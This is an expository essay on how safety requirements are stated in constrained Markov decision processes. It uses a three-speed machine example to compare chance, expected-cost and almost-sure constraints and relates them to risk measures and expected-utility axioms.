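# Risk attitudes and hard guarantees in sequential decisions under safety constraints

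## The decision problem and five ways to state a safety requirement

Sequential decision-making under safety constraints is the study of how to choose actions well over many steps, when chance affects the outcome of each step and the system must stay within acceptable conditions throughout. Engineers face this problem in air-traffic control, self-driving cars, irrigation and medical devices. Researchers in operations research, control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) have all studied it, using partly overlapping vocabularies. All three fields distinguish between an objective to be maximized and a safety requirement that a plan either meets or fails.

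The requirement "the vehicle should not collide" might mean that a collision is impossible, that one is unlikely over the whole trip, that one is unlikely in any given second, or that the average number of collisions over many trips stays low. These interpretations permit different behaviour, and a plan that meets one can miss another by a factor of ten.

A risk attitude is the way a decision maker takes account of more than the average outcome when ranking uncertain prospects. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who agree on how good a restaurant is and on their 50% chance of getting a table, but choose differently because one prefers a certain, mediocre meal elsewhere. People differ in their risk attitudes, and there is no settled answer to whose attitude should count when one party acts for another. It would therefore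 be convenient to have a safety rule that one can state and check without first determining anyone's risk attitude.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each step the system is in some state s, which describes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The decision maker takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

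A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives the action, or a probability over actions, for each situation the decision maker may be in. The horizon N is the number of steps over which the requirement applies. Without a safety requirement, the task is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, E(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)), averaged over the paths that chance might produce under that policy. Control papers usually minimise a cost instead, which is equivalent to maximising a reward with the opposite sign.

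The safe set S contains the states in which the system has to remain. A violation is the event that the state leaves S at least once within the horizon. Adding a safety constraint to the model turns it into a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) states the general problem as maximising expected reward while keeping some statistical measure of a safety cost below a bound. The constraint forms below are different choices of that measure.

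### A machine with three speeds

A machine runs for ten shifts, and before each shift the operator chooses a speed. Slow yields 1 unit of output with no risk of failure, Medium yields 3 units with a failure risk of 0.001, and Fast yields 5 units with a failure risk of 0.01. A failure ends production for good, but the output of that shift still counts.

If the operator keeps to one speed with failure risk p, the machine is still running at the start of shift t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. The probability of a violation over the ten shifts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The expected number of shifts worked is the sum of (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ over the ten shifts, and multiplying it by the output per shift gives the expected total. At Medium, the machine works 9.955 shifts on average and produces 3 units per shift, so the expected total is 29.87 units.

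| Speed in all ten shifts | Output per shift | Failure risk per shift | Expected total output | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.001 | 29.87 | 0.00996 |
| Fast | 5 | 0.01 | 47.81 | 0.0956 |

The operator could also change speed from shift to shift, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules, but the three constant-speed schedules are enough to tell the constraint forms apart.

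The machine has three states: running, failed and stopped. It spends one step in "failed" and then moves to "stopped", which belongs to the safe set because nothing further can go wrong there. A failure therefore counts only in the shift where it happens.

### Limits on probability: each step or the whole run

The stage-wise chance constraint limits the probability of being unsafe at each single step:

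P(sₜ ∉ S) ≤ δ for every t = 1, …, N

The number δ is the tolerance. Control papers often state the safety level α = 1 − δ instead, so a tolerance of 0.01 appears as a safety level of 0.99.

Authors differ on the point from which they compute this probability. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, compute it from the starting state. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, describe a limit that applies at each step to the next state only, given the state the system has actually reached. The second approach is stricter. Suppose a policy leads with probability one half to a state where the next step has a risk of 0.02, and otherwise to a state with no risk. The risk at that step is 0.01 when computed from the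 start, which satisfies a limit of 0.01, but 0.02 when computed from the risky state, which violates it.

For the machine, Fast meets a stage-wise limit of 0.01 under both calculations. A machine running at Fast has a risk of exactly 0.01 in the coming shift. Seen from the start, the probability that it fails in shift t is 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ × 0.01, which falls to 0.0091 by the tenth shift because the machine may have failed earlier.

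The joint chance constraint limits the probability of being unsafe at any step of the whole horizon:

P(sₜ ∉ S for at least one t = 1, …, N) ≤ δ

Wang and Gros call it a mission-wide constraint. With δ = 0.01, Fast now fails, since its violation probability of 0.0956 is almost ten times the limit. Medium just passes, at 0.00996. If a contract allowed "at most a one per cent risk of failure", an operator could defend Fast if the clause applied to each shift, or Medium if it applied to the whole job. The two policies differ by 18 units of expected output.

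Wang and Gros think the mission-wide form of a safety requirement is arguably more meaningful than the stage-wise form, because a driver cares about a collision on the trip and only indirectly about the collision risk at each instant. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, take the same view of tasks with a definite end. The stage-wise form is still used largely because it is easier to handle. It sets a separate condition for each step, whereas the mission-wide form involves the probability of entire paths.

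The way a model records failures can blur this contrast. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) models failure as an absorbing state, one that the system never leaves. Being safe at the last step then implies having been safe all along, so a limit on the final state alone is already a joint constraint. If the machine stayed in "failed" for the rest of the ten shifts, Fast would have a probability of 0.0199 of being in that state after two shifts and 0.0956 after ten. It would then break the stage-wise limit that it meets when a failure counts only once, although the machine and its risks are the same. Anyone who reads a per-step safety figure needs to know which convention it uses.

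The 2026 paper also distinguishes violations that a system can undo from those it cannot. An office at 26 °C in summer when the target was 23 °C can cool down again, so it makes sense to ask how often it exceeds the limit. An aircraft cannot recover from a crash, and for such failures the joint form seems the natural one because the failure can happen only once.

### A limit on average cost

The expected-cost constraint limits the average total of a safety cost added up over the horizon:

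E(Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)) ≤ d

Here c(s, a) is the nonnegative safety cost of a single step, and d is the limit. The simplest c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so the total is the number of unsafe steps. The cost can also depend on how severe the violation is, for instance the number of degrees above a temperature limit.

Because the machine can fail at most once, its expected number of failures equals its violation probability, which is 0.00996 at Medium and 0.0956 at Fast. For systems that can be unsafe many times, Cordiano and colleagues add a marker to the state that is 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at every other step. The marker's expected sum then equals the joint violation probability, so a limit on that probability becomes an ordinary limit on an expected sum.

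Without such a marker, the two quantities differ. Suppose the owner assigns a cost of 1 to the shift in which the machine fails and to each scheduled shift after that. The expected cost is then 0.055 at Medium and 0.53 at Fast, more than five times the violation probabilities, because it measures expected downtime rather than the chance of a breakdown. A limit of 0.01 on the expected cost would exclude Medium.

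Discounting moves the figure in the other direction. Many reinforcement learning papers multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1, to match how they treat the reward. With γ = 0.9, the discounted expected number of failures at Fast is 0.057, while the true violation probability is 0.0956. Discounting gives late breakdowns less weight even though they matter as much as early ones, so a limit on the discounted cost can understate the risk considerably.

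### Guarantees with probability one

The remaining two forms leave no tolerance. An almost-sure guarantee at every step requires

P(sₜ ∈ S) = 1 for every t = 1, …, N

and a version for graded costs replaces sₜ ∈ S with the condition that the cost of the step stays within a fixed limit. "Almost surely" is the mathematician's term for "with probability one". In a model with finitely many outcomes, each of positive probability, it means that no outcome violates the requirement. In a model with a continuum of outcomes, a violating outcome may exist on paper as long as the whole collection of such outcomes has probability zero. In both cases the guarantee concerns the model. If the engineer who rated Slow as free of risk was mistaken, the operator has a proof about a machine that does not exist.

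Slow is the only constant speed that satisfies this guarantee, and switching to it from Medium gives up about two thirds of the output. Medium and every other schedule with a risky shift fail the guarantee, because it does not allow even a small violation probability such as 0.00996.

The almost-sure limit on an accumulated cost applies to the total instead:

P(Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Safety depends on the total energy used rather than the energy used in any single kilometre. An expected-cost constraint would fit this case poorly, because a car that stays within its charge on average could still strand its passengers on many trips. An almost-sure limit on the total rules that out on every trip that has positive probability under the model, while leaving the driver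 free to use more energy in one place and save it in another.

This form adds little when it limits the number of times the machine fails. A limit of zero is the same as the every-step guarantee, and a limit of one excludes nothing because the machine cannot fail twice. The table compares the three speeds.

| Requirement | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability at most 0.01 in each shift | meets it | meets it | meets it |
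| Failure probability at most 0.01 over ten shifts | meets it | meets it (0.00996) | fails (0.0956) |
| Expected number of failures at most 0.01 | meets it | meets it (0.00996) | fails (0.0956) |
| Safe at every step with probability one | meets it | fails | fails |
| At most one failure in total, with probability one | meets it | meets it | meets it |

### How the forms relate

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts constraints into seven problems, which cover all five forms above. Two limit an expected total, one for a general cost and one for a cost that only marks unsafe states. A third uses the joint chance constraint. A fourth limits the expected cost at each step, with a limit that may change over time. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, this is the stage-wise chance constraint, because the expected cost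 at each step is then the probability of being in an unsafe state. The last three require their limits to hold with probability one. One limits the total cost, one limits the cost at each step by a fixed threshold, and one limits the cost at each step by a threshold that varies with time, such as a speed limit that changes along a road.

According to the survey, limiting the expected total cost is among the most popular of these ways to state a safety requirement. This is mostly for convenience, because a cost that adds up the same way as the reward fits into the same algorithms.

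Wachi and colleagues then ask when one problem can stand in for another. They call a constraint transformable into a second one if some version of the second allows exactly the same policies, and they call the second a conservative approximation if it allows only policies that the first also allows. If each cost is subtracted from the limit d as it arises, the total stays within d exactly when no single cost exceeds the amount then remaining, because costs are never negative. An almost-sure limit on the total is therefore equivalent to an almost-sure limit at every step, provided that the decision maker keeps track of the remaining amount.

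The survey extends this argument to expected totals, using the average remaining amount as the threshold at each step. The algebra is correct, but the result is less useful for writing a specification because the average remaining amount depends on the policy being examined. A designer therefore cannot set numerical thresholds in advance.

For the joint chance constraint, the survey has a relation in one direction only. Boole's inequality states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to unsafe steps, it gives

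P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E(number of unsafe steps)

A policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps within δ therefore meets the joint limit, although some policies that meet the joint limit exceed δ unsafe steps in expectation. The survey's theorem states this result for the per-step problem, but the proof concerns the undiscounted expected total. A per-step limit does not always protect the whole run. Fast, for example, meets a limit of 0.01 in every shift but far exceeds the joint limit of 0.01.

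Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez classify these safety requirements by whether they apply to totals or single steps, and whether they limit averages or probabilities. One condition on their list includes several of the others as special cases. It limits the probability that a total cost exceeds a threshold: P(Σₜ c > η) ≤ ε. If the cost marks unsafe states and η is zero, this is the joint chance constraint with tolerance ε. If ε is zero, it is the almost-sure limit on an accumulated cost.

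The difference between stage-wise and joint limits also disappears at zero tolerance. If a policy is safe at each step with probability one, the risks at the individual steps add up to zero, so the policy is safe over the whole run with probability one.

### What the horizon does

A joint limit means little without a stated horizon. Medium has a violation probability of 0.00996 over ten shifts, 0.095 over a hundred and 0.63 over a thousand. A hundred shifts at Medium are about as dangerous as ten at Fast. An operator who chose Medium for a ten-shift job and kept going for a thousand shifts would more likely than not break the machine, even though the risk in each shift never exceeded one in a thousand.

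Wang and Gros use Boole's inequality to derive a per-step limit that is sufficient to keep the whole run within a joint tolerance δ. Expressed as a tolerance, this limit is δ/N, the joint tolerance divided equally among the N steps. For δ = 0.01 and ten shifts, it is 0.001, which equals the risk of Medium. For a thousand shifts, it is 0.00001, a hundredth of Medium's risk. As N grows, the permitted risk per step approaches zero, and Wang and Gros remark that the stage-wise constraints effectively become hard constraints.

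Another way to handle long or open-ended operation is to let the allowance grow with time. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) defines an interval risk bound, which caps the probability of a collision by time T at a fixed part plus a part proportional to T. Setting the proportional part to zero gives a limit for a whole task, and setting the fixed part to zero gives a rate, such as a certain probability per million steps. Medium satisfies a rate of 0.001 per shift over any period. But the guarantee weakens as the period lengthens, and after a thousand shifts the allowance reaches a probability of one, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

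With no end date, a constant risk per shift makes failure at some point certain. The probability that Medium survives N shifts is 0.999ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows. The same holds whenever the risk at each step, given that the system is still safe, stays above some fixed positive number. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues observe that under mild assumptions on the dynamics, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, and they see this as a reason stage-wise constraints are so common in work on infinite horizons. No policy for such a system could satisfy a joint limit with a tolerance below one.

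This conclusion need not hold if the risk shrinks fast enough. Suppose an engineer improves the machine after every shift so that its risk halves each time, from 0.005 to 0.0025 and so on. These risks add up to 0.01, so by Boole's inequality the probability that the machine ever fails, over an unlimited number of shifts, is at most 0.01. If the risk in shift t is instead 0.01/t, it also falls towards zero, but the sum of the risks grows without bound and failure is again certain in the long run. However, the probability of failure passes one half only after about 10³⁰ shifts, so a true statement about an infinite horizon can be irrelevant to the lifetime of a real machine.

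Cordiano and colleagues show that shrinking risks can arise without an engineer who keeps improving the equipment. Earlier work on infinite horizons commonly assumed bounded disturbances, so that no single shock could exceed a known size. Their example drops that assumption. It is a system that a suitable policy steers towards a target point, in such a way that the average squared distance from the target at step t is at most cρᵗ times the squared starting distance, for a constant c and a factor ρ below 1. This can happen when the disturbances scale with the distance from the target, or when they die down over time. Suppose also that every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least a. Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large value by the average divided by that value, then limits the risk at each step, and adding up the steps gives

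P(ever unsafe) ≤ c × (starting distance)² / (a(1 − ρ))

With c = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a = 1, a tolerance of 0.01 holds forever if the system starts within about 0.07 of the target. The bound is crude, and the true risk may be far smaller, but the bound still shows that a joint limit over an infinite horizon can be met even when shocks have no maximum size.

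## Which risk attitude each safety constraint assumes

Two constraints assume the same risk attitude if they allow the same policies, even if their formulas differ. To compare them, we can describe each policy by the losses it may cause and their probabilities, and check which policies each constraint allows. The answer depends heavily on whether a violation is a single yes-or-no event or a loss that varies in size.

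### Violations that either happen or do not

Let the loss X be 1 if a violation occurs within the horizon and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a violation. A risk measure turns this uncertain loss into one number that a designer can limit. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, describe the expectation as risk neutral and the worst case as "very risk averse". Most other measures lie between the two.

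The expectation of X is simply p. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases. Jiang and Powell (2017), in *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, give a formula for it that also covers losses with only a few possible values:

CVaR(X) = minimum over u of { u + E[(X − u)⁺] / β }

Here (X − u)⁺ is the amount by which X exceeds u, or zero if it does not. For a yes-or-no loss and u between 0 and 1, the expression in braces equals u + p(1 − u)/β. This is linear in u, so its minimum is at u = 0 or u = 1, and CVaR is min(1, p/β). For example, if violations occur in 1% of runs, they make up a fifth of the worst 5%, and CVaR over that 5% is 0.2.

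The exponential risk, also known as entropic risk, gives extra weight to bad outcomes through a parameter θ above zero:

(1/θ) ln E(e^(θX)) = ln(1 + p(e^θ − 1)) / θ

This is nearly p when θ is close to zero. If p is positive, it approaches 1, the worst case, as θ grows. The table applies these measures to the three-speed machine, along with value-at-risk, which behaves differently.

| Risk measure | Slow | Medium | Fast | Limit that amounts to p ≤ 0.01 |
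|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0 | 0.00996 | 0.0956 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 0.199 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exponential risk, θ = 5 | 0 | 0.1806 | 0.543 | 0.1812 |
| Value-at-risk, worst 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expectation, CVaR and exponential risk all rank policies by p. CVaR stops rising once p reaches β, so it cannot separate Fast from a policy that is certain to fail, but it never reverses the order. The rankings agree because each measure depends only on the probabilities of the losses, not on which events cause them, a property Petrik and Ghavamzadeh call "law invariance". For a yes-or-no loss, such a measure can depend only on p, and no sensible measure improves as p rises.

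Risk attitudes therefore differ only in where the limit lies. That difference can still be large if people quote a limit without naming the measure. A limit of 0.1 on the expectation allows all three speeds. The same limit on CVaR over the worst 5% requires p ≤ 0.005, and on exponential risk with θ = 5 it requires p ≤ 0.0044, so both exclude even Medium.

This disagreement disappears when the limit is zero. The expectation, CVaR, exponential risk and the worst case are all zero exactly when p is zero, so a risk-neutral designer and an extremely cautious one would accept the same policies. The same is true of graded losses that are never negative. The expectation of such a loss is zero only if the loss is zero with probability one, and the other three measures are never below the expectation. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional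 Value-at-Risk*, limit the CVaR of the distance between the state and the safe set, and note that a limit of zero makes this a hard constraint.

The stage-wise chance constraint depends on how a policy spreads its risk over time, so it does not fit this pattern. Suppose one schedule has a violation probability of 0.02 in a single shift, and another has about 0.002 in each of ten shifts, for a total of 0.02 in both cases. A stage-wise limit of 0.01 forbids the first schedule and allows the second. This implies an aversion to concentrated risk, which few operators would have about a machine that can fail only once.

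### Why value-at-risk is the exception

Value-at-risk is a quantile, the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − β. For a yes-or-no loss that occurs with probability p, it is 0 if p is at most β and 1 otherwise. A limit of zero on value-at-risk is therefore a joint chance constraint with tolerance β. With β = 1%, Medium has a value-at-risk of zero even though it breaks the machine in about one run in a hundred.

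Value-at-risk can also be zero for each part of a system and positive for the whole. Two independent machines that each fail with probability 0.009 both have a value-at-risk of zero over the worst 1%. The probability that at least one fails is 0.0179, so their combined value-at-risk is 1. Jiang and Powell mention this failure of subadditivity, the property that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. They also cite authors who defend value-at-risk because it is usually subadditive in practice, and report that some practitioners in finance and insurance find CVaR too conservative.

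### Losses of different sizes

When violations differ in size, their probability p does not fully describe a policy. For example, policy A might lose 10 with probability 0.01, while policy B loses 100 with probability 0.005.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any loss | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 50 |
| Exponential risk, θ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 47.1 |

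A limit of 0.005 on the probability of any loss allows only B. A limit of 0.2 on the expected loss allows only A. CVaR also favours A, as does exponential risk, by a factor of almost 300. Value-at-risk favours B at the 0.75% tail level, where it is 10 for A and 0 for B, but favours A at the 0.4% level, where it is 10 for A and 100 for B.

A limit on probability treats every violation as equally bad. That may be reasonable for a plane crash but is hard to defend for a flood or a financial loss. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh illustrate the problem with an uninsured driver who has a 7.5% chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one costing $10,000. At the 5% level, the value-at-risk is $2,500, and the CVaR, which averages the worst 5% of cases, is $3,250. If the major accident costs $1,000,000 instead, the value-at-risk is still $2,500, while the CVaR rises to $102,250.

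This matters more when someone optimises under the limit than when someone only reports the figure. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) studied an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth while keeping the probability of ending below a floor within a tolerance. They assumed a complete market, in which the investor can buy any pattern of wealth across outcomes. Wealth is most expensive to buy for the outcomes in which the market does worst.

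For example, an investor with 100 units of wealth and logarithmic utility faces a good year with probability 0.79, a slump with probability 0.20 or a crash with probability 0.01. She can buy claims that each pay 1 unit in one of these outcomes, at prices of 0.73 for the good year, 0.25 for the slump and 0.02 for the crash. Without a safety constraint, she maximizes expected utility by spending her wealth in proportion to the probabilities: 79 on the good year, 20 on the slump and 1 on the crash.

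Now suppose that her wealth may fall below 95 with probability at most 0.01. The cheapest way to comply is to guarantee herself 95 units in a slump but not in a crash. She spends 23.75 on this guarantee and divides the remaining 76.25 between the good year and the crash in the ratio 79 to 1. She ends up with less in a crash than she would have had without the limit.

| Requirement | Wealth in a good year | In a slump | In a crash |
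|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108.2 | 80 | 50 |
| Below 95 with probability at most 0.01 | 103.1 | 95 | 47.7 |
| Market cost of covering the shortfall below 95 at most 0.5 | 102.5 | 95 | 70 |
| Never below 95 | 101.8 | 95 | 95 |

Basak and Shapiro derive the same pattern in general. The investor insures herself fully against moderately bad outcomes and not at all against the worst ones, whose total probability equals the tolerance. For a standard family of utility functions and a market with constant parameters, they prove that the expected extreme loss is at least as large as it would be without the limit. When the tolerance is zero, the investor has to insure against every bad outcome, so the problem disappears.

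Their investor also behaves strangely during the year. In an example with a tolerance of 0.01 and a floor at 90% of initial wealth, halfway through the year she holds less stock than an unconstrained investor when conditions are slightly unfavourable. If conditions get worse while the floor is still within reach, she holds considerably more, in the hope of recovering. As a remedy, they suggest limiting the expected loss, measured at market prices, as in the third row of the table. Wealth in the worst outcomes is then higher than without any limit.

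These results come from a model and depend on the details of the market. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found in a related model that investors who manage value-at-risk tend to reduce market volatility, although in some cases they raise the probability of extreme losses. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the investor moves towards insuring all outcomes, which makes the problem less severe. The remedy also has limits. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong, 2017) finds that in many standard market models, a limit on expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) does not reduce at all the utility available to investors who seek risk when facing losses, whereas a limit based on a moderately risk-averse utility function can.

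The same mechanism applies outside finance. If a constraint limits the probability of violations and nothing penalises their size, an optimiser can increase reward by allowing violations where avoiding them would reduce reward the most, and those may well be the worst violations.

### The price hidden in a tolerance

Even when all violations are equally bad, a tolerance implies a judgement about how much reward it is worth giving up to avoid one. The implied price of violation makes this judgement visible. It is the penalty λ for which maximising

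E(total output) − λ × P(violation)

leads to the same policy as the constraint.

In the last shift, running the machine at Medium instead of Slow adds 2 units of output and raises the risk of failure by 0.001, which is worthwhile if λ is below 2/0.001 = 2,000. Running it at Fast instead of Medium adds another 2 units but raises the risk by 0.009, which is worthwhile if λ is below 2/0.009, or about 222. The thresholds are slightly lower in earlier shifts (about 1,991 and 196 in the first), because a failure in those shifts also ends later production.

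If the tolerance is 0.0099, running all ten shifts at Medium slightly exceeds it, with a violation probability of 0.00996. The best fixed schedule uses Slow in the first shift and Medium in the other nine. It yields 27.89 units instead of 29.87 and lowers the violation probability by 0.00099, so the operator gives up about 1,991 units of output per violation avoided. If the tolerance is 0.01, Medium is allowed in every shift. The operator can use the remaining tolerance to run the last shift at Fast with a low probability, which gains only 222 units per additional violation.

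| Tolerance | Implied price per violation (units of output) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 or more |
| Above 0 but below 0.00996 | 1,991 to 2,000 |
| Above 0.00996 but below 0.0956 | 196 to 222 |
| 0.0956 or more | 0 |

Whoever writes the specification probably sees little difference between a tolerance of 0.0099 and one of 0.01, yet the implied price per breakdown changes by a factor of nine. That price, which nobody chose, also depends on things unrelated to safety. If the market value of output doubles, the same tolerance implies twice the price per breakdown, even though a breakdown does no more harm than before.

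Engineers have still had reasons to prefer a tolerance to a penalty. Tech Briefs describes work by Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which was meant to replace an "arbitrary penalty" on failure states because such a penalty does not explicitly bound the probability of mission failure. Their method then moves the constraint into the objective as a penalty whose size is computed. *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control via Path Integral and Finite Difference Methods* (2022) starts with a penalty instead. It adds a fixed multiple of the joint violation probability to the objective, leaves open exactly how that multiple relates to the tolerance, and adjusts the multiple until the system is safe enough. It seems sensible to calculate and report both the penalty and the risk, since a designer who specifies only one does not know the other.

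Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, describes the risk attitude behind a fixed penalty on the probability of ruin. Building on a result by Harry Markowitz, he shows that an investor who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the axioms of expected utility, must rank portfolios by expected wealth minus a constant times the probability of ruin. She is risk-neutral when ruin is impossible, but if she starts at or above the survival level, she refuses every fair gamble that could ruin her.

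Some solutions under a tolerance do not correspond to any price. In an example by Arzac, there are three candidate portfolios.

| Portfolio | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Bold | 0.75 | 1.12 |

A tolerance of 0.6 selects the middle portfolio. However, tossing a fair coin to choose between the cautious and the bold portfolios would give the same probability of ruin, 0.55, and a higher expected wealth, 1.005. Whatever the penalty on the probability of ruin, at least one of these two portfolios is better than the middle one. Arzac concludes that an investor should work out the solutions for all tolerances and remove the inefficient ones before choosing. In a sequential problem, the decision maker can close such gaps by randomising between policies, if the application permits it. *Preference-fitting Framework* (2026)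 similarly argues that an investor who adopts a value-at-risk limit is in effect altering her utility function, but that in some cases no suitable multiplier exists and no utility function describes her choices.

### Tolerances and the axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory offers a stricter test, because it asks whether a constraint could express any consistent set of preferences. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, list the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness and transitivity require that the decision maker can compare any two prospects and that the comparisons do not run in circles. The other two concern mixtures, in which chance decides which prospect the decision maker receives:

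- Independence: if Q is better than R, then a mixture of Q and T is better than the same mixture of R and T, for any third prospect T.
- Continuity: if Q lies between a better and a worse prospect, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as Q.

A decision maker who satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ranks prospects by the expected value of a single utility number. A fixed penalty per violation is consistent with this, since it subtracts λ from the utility of every outcome with a violation.

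A constraint that tolerates a positive probability of violation breaks the independence axiom. Let the tolerance δ be 0.01, and suppose that Q is safe and yields 10 units, while R yields 30 units with a violation probability of 0.02. The constraint forbids R, so Q is better. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides whether the operator receives her chosen prospect or a third one, T, which is safe and yields 10 units. If she chose Q, she expects 10 units with no risk. If she chose R, she expects 20 units with a violation probability of 0.01. Both mixtures respect the tolerance, so the mixture with R is better. Mixing Q and R with the same T has reversed their order, which independence forbids. An expected-cost constraint with a positive limit breaks independence in the same way, because a mixture's expected cost, like its violation probability, is the weighted average of those of its components.

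The reversal gives the operator a reason not to look at the coin. Before the toss, she may plan to carry out R if the coin lands heads. Once she learns that it has landed heads, R has a violation probability of 0.02 and the constraint forbids it. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that every violation of independence leads to some situation in which the decision maker prefers to avoid information.

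A positive tolerance breaks continuity too. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and a safe prospect that yields 20 units is mixed with a certain violation that yields nothing. If the violation's probability is at most 0.01, the mixture yields at least 19.8 units on average and beats a safe prospect of 10. Just above 0.01, the mixture is forbidden, so it goes from better than the safe 10 to worse without ever being equally good. Arzac credits Karl Borch with observing that no utility function can represent a ranking with a fixed tolerance.

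*On the ''Bayesability'' of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986) shows that when a problem has finitely many options and the best unconstrained option can miss the goal, no single utility function reproduces the constraint's choices at every tolerance. This holds even if the function may rank the remaining prospects differently. The machine is such a problem, since Fast produces the most output and can fail.

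Critics have taken such results as a reason to give up chance constraints. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared them with models that put an explicit cost on correcting a shortfall, and judged chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". A response in the same journal argued that the critics had analysed their own example wrongly. Even if the response is right about the example, chance constraints still conflict with independence. A defender would have to say that the tolerance is a rule imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, and was never meant to express the decision maker's preferences. That is a fair description of many safety standards, but it doesn't explain how the regulator chose the tolerance.

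### Absolute priority for safety

The decision maker can keep independence by first minimising the violation probability and using expected reward only to choose among equally safe policies. If some policy is safe with probability one, this rule selects the best policy under the almost-sure guarantee. If none is, it still selects the safest policy available.

Independence holds because a mixture's violation probability and expected reward are weighted averages of those of its parts. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, therefore cannot change their order. Continuity fails because a prospect with any chance of a violation, however small, is worse than every safe prospect, so no mixture of a violation and the better of two safe prospects is exactly as good as the worse one.

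Shakerinava and colleagues state this property as an axiom they name Safety First. They rely on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that a list of utilities can represent preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity. The decision maker compares the first entries of two lists, and compares the next entries only if the first are equal. In a four-step example, the best policy gives up a high reward on one side because the other side is safer. From a different state, where both sides are equally safe, it pursues the high reward.

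Under this priority, a small reduction in risk can outweigh a large loss of output. Suppose Slow had a failure risk of 0.0009 per shift instead of zero, while Medium stayed at 0.001. The rule would still choose Slow, giving up two thirds of the output to lower the violation probability over ten shifts from 0.00996 to 0.00896.

The almost-sure rule is arguably a way to avoid choosing a risk attitude rather than a risk attitude itself, because expectation, CVaR and exponential risk agree at zero. A designer who requires a violation probability of zero does not have to choose among them or pick values for β and θ, and people who disagree about those choices can check the requirement and reach the same verdict. The rule also does not restrict how the designer treats variation in reward. The usual objective, expected reward, is risk neutral, but a designer could replace it with a cautious one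 and leave the safety requirement unchanged.

The opposing argument is that the almost-sure rule does rank uncertain prospects, and in an extreme way. It puts Slow above Medium, and would do so even if Medium's risk were one in a billion. For the machine, a penalty of 2,000 units per failure has the same effect, but only because there are three speeds. Suppose the operator had a continuous dial in the last shift and could gain √p units of output by accepting a failure risk of p. With a penalty of λ per failure, she would choose p = 1/(4λ²), which is small but never zero, so no finite penalty reproduces the rule in that case. Under the rule, how bad a state is also depends only on which side of the safe set's boundary it lies, so a state just outside counts as infinitely worse than one just inside.

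The objection seems right about one step, the move from refusing a violation that is sure to happen to refusing any chance of one, however small. Someone may believe that no amount of output justifies a sure violation and still accept a one-in-a-billion chance of one, as people do whenever they drive to work. The move adds a very cautious judgement about risk to the judgement about how bad violations are. The almost-sure rule therefore settles which risk measure to use only for those who already accept that safety has absolute priority over reward, and whether to accept that is as much a moral question as a technical one.

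## Guaranteeing safety with probability one

A designer who gives safety absolute priority still has to find out whether any policy satisfies the almost-sure guarantee and, if so, which policies do. If the model has finitely many states and actions, a short algorithm can determine both from the safe set and a list of the states that can follow each state-action pair. It does not use probabilities, rewards or risk measures.

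### The safe kernel and the permitted actions

The safe kernel consists of the states from which some policy keeps the system in the safe set with probability one. Ecosystem modelers call the same idea the viability kernel, which *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) credits to a 1991 work by Jean-Pierre Aubin.

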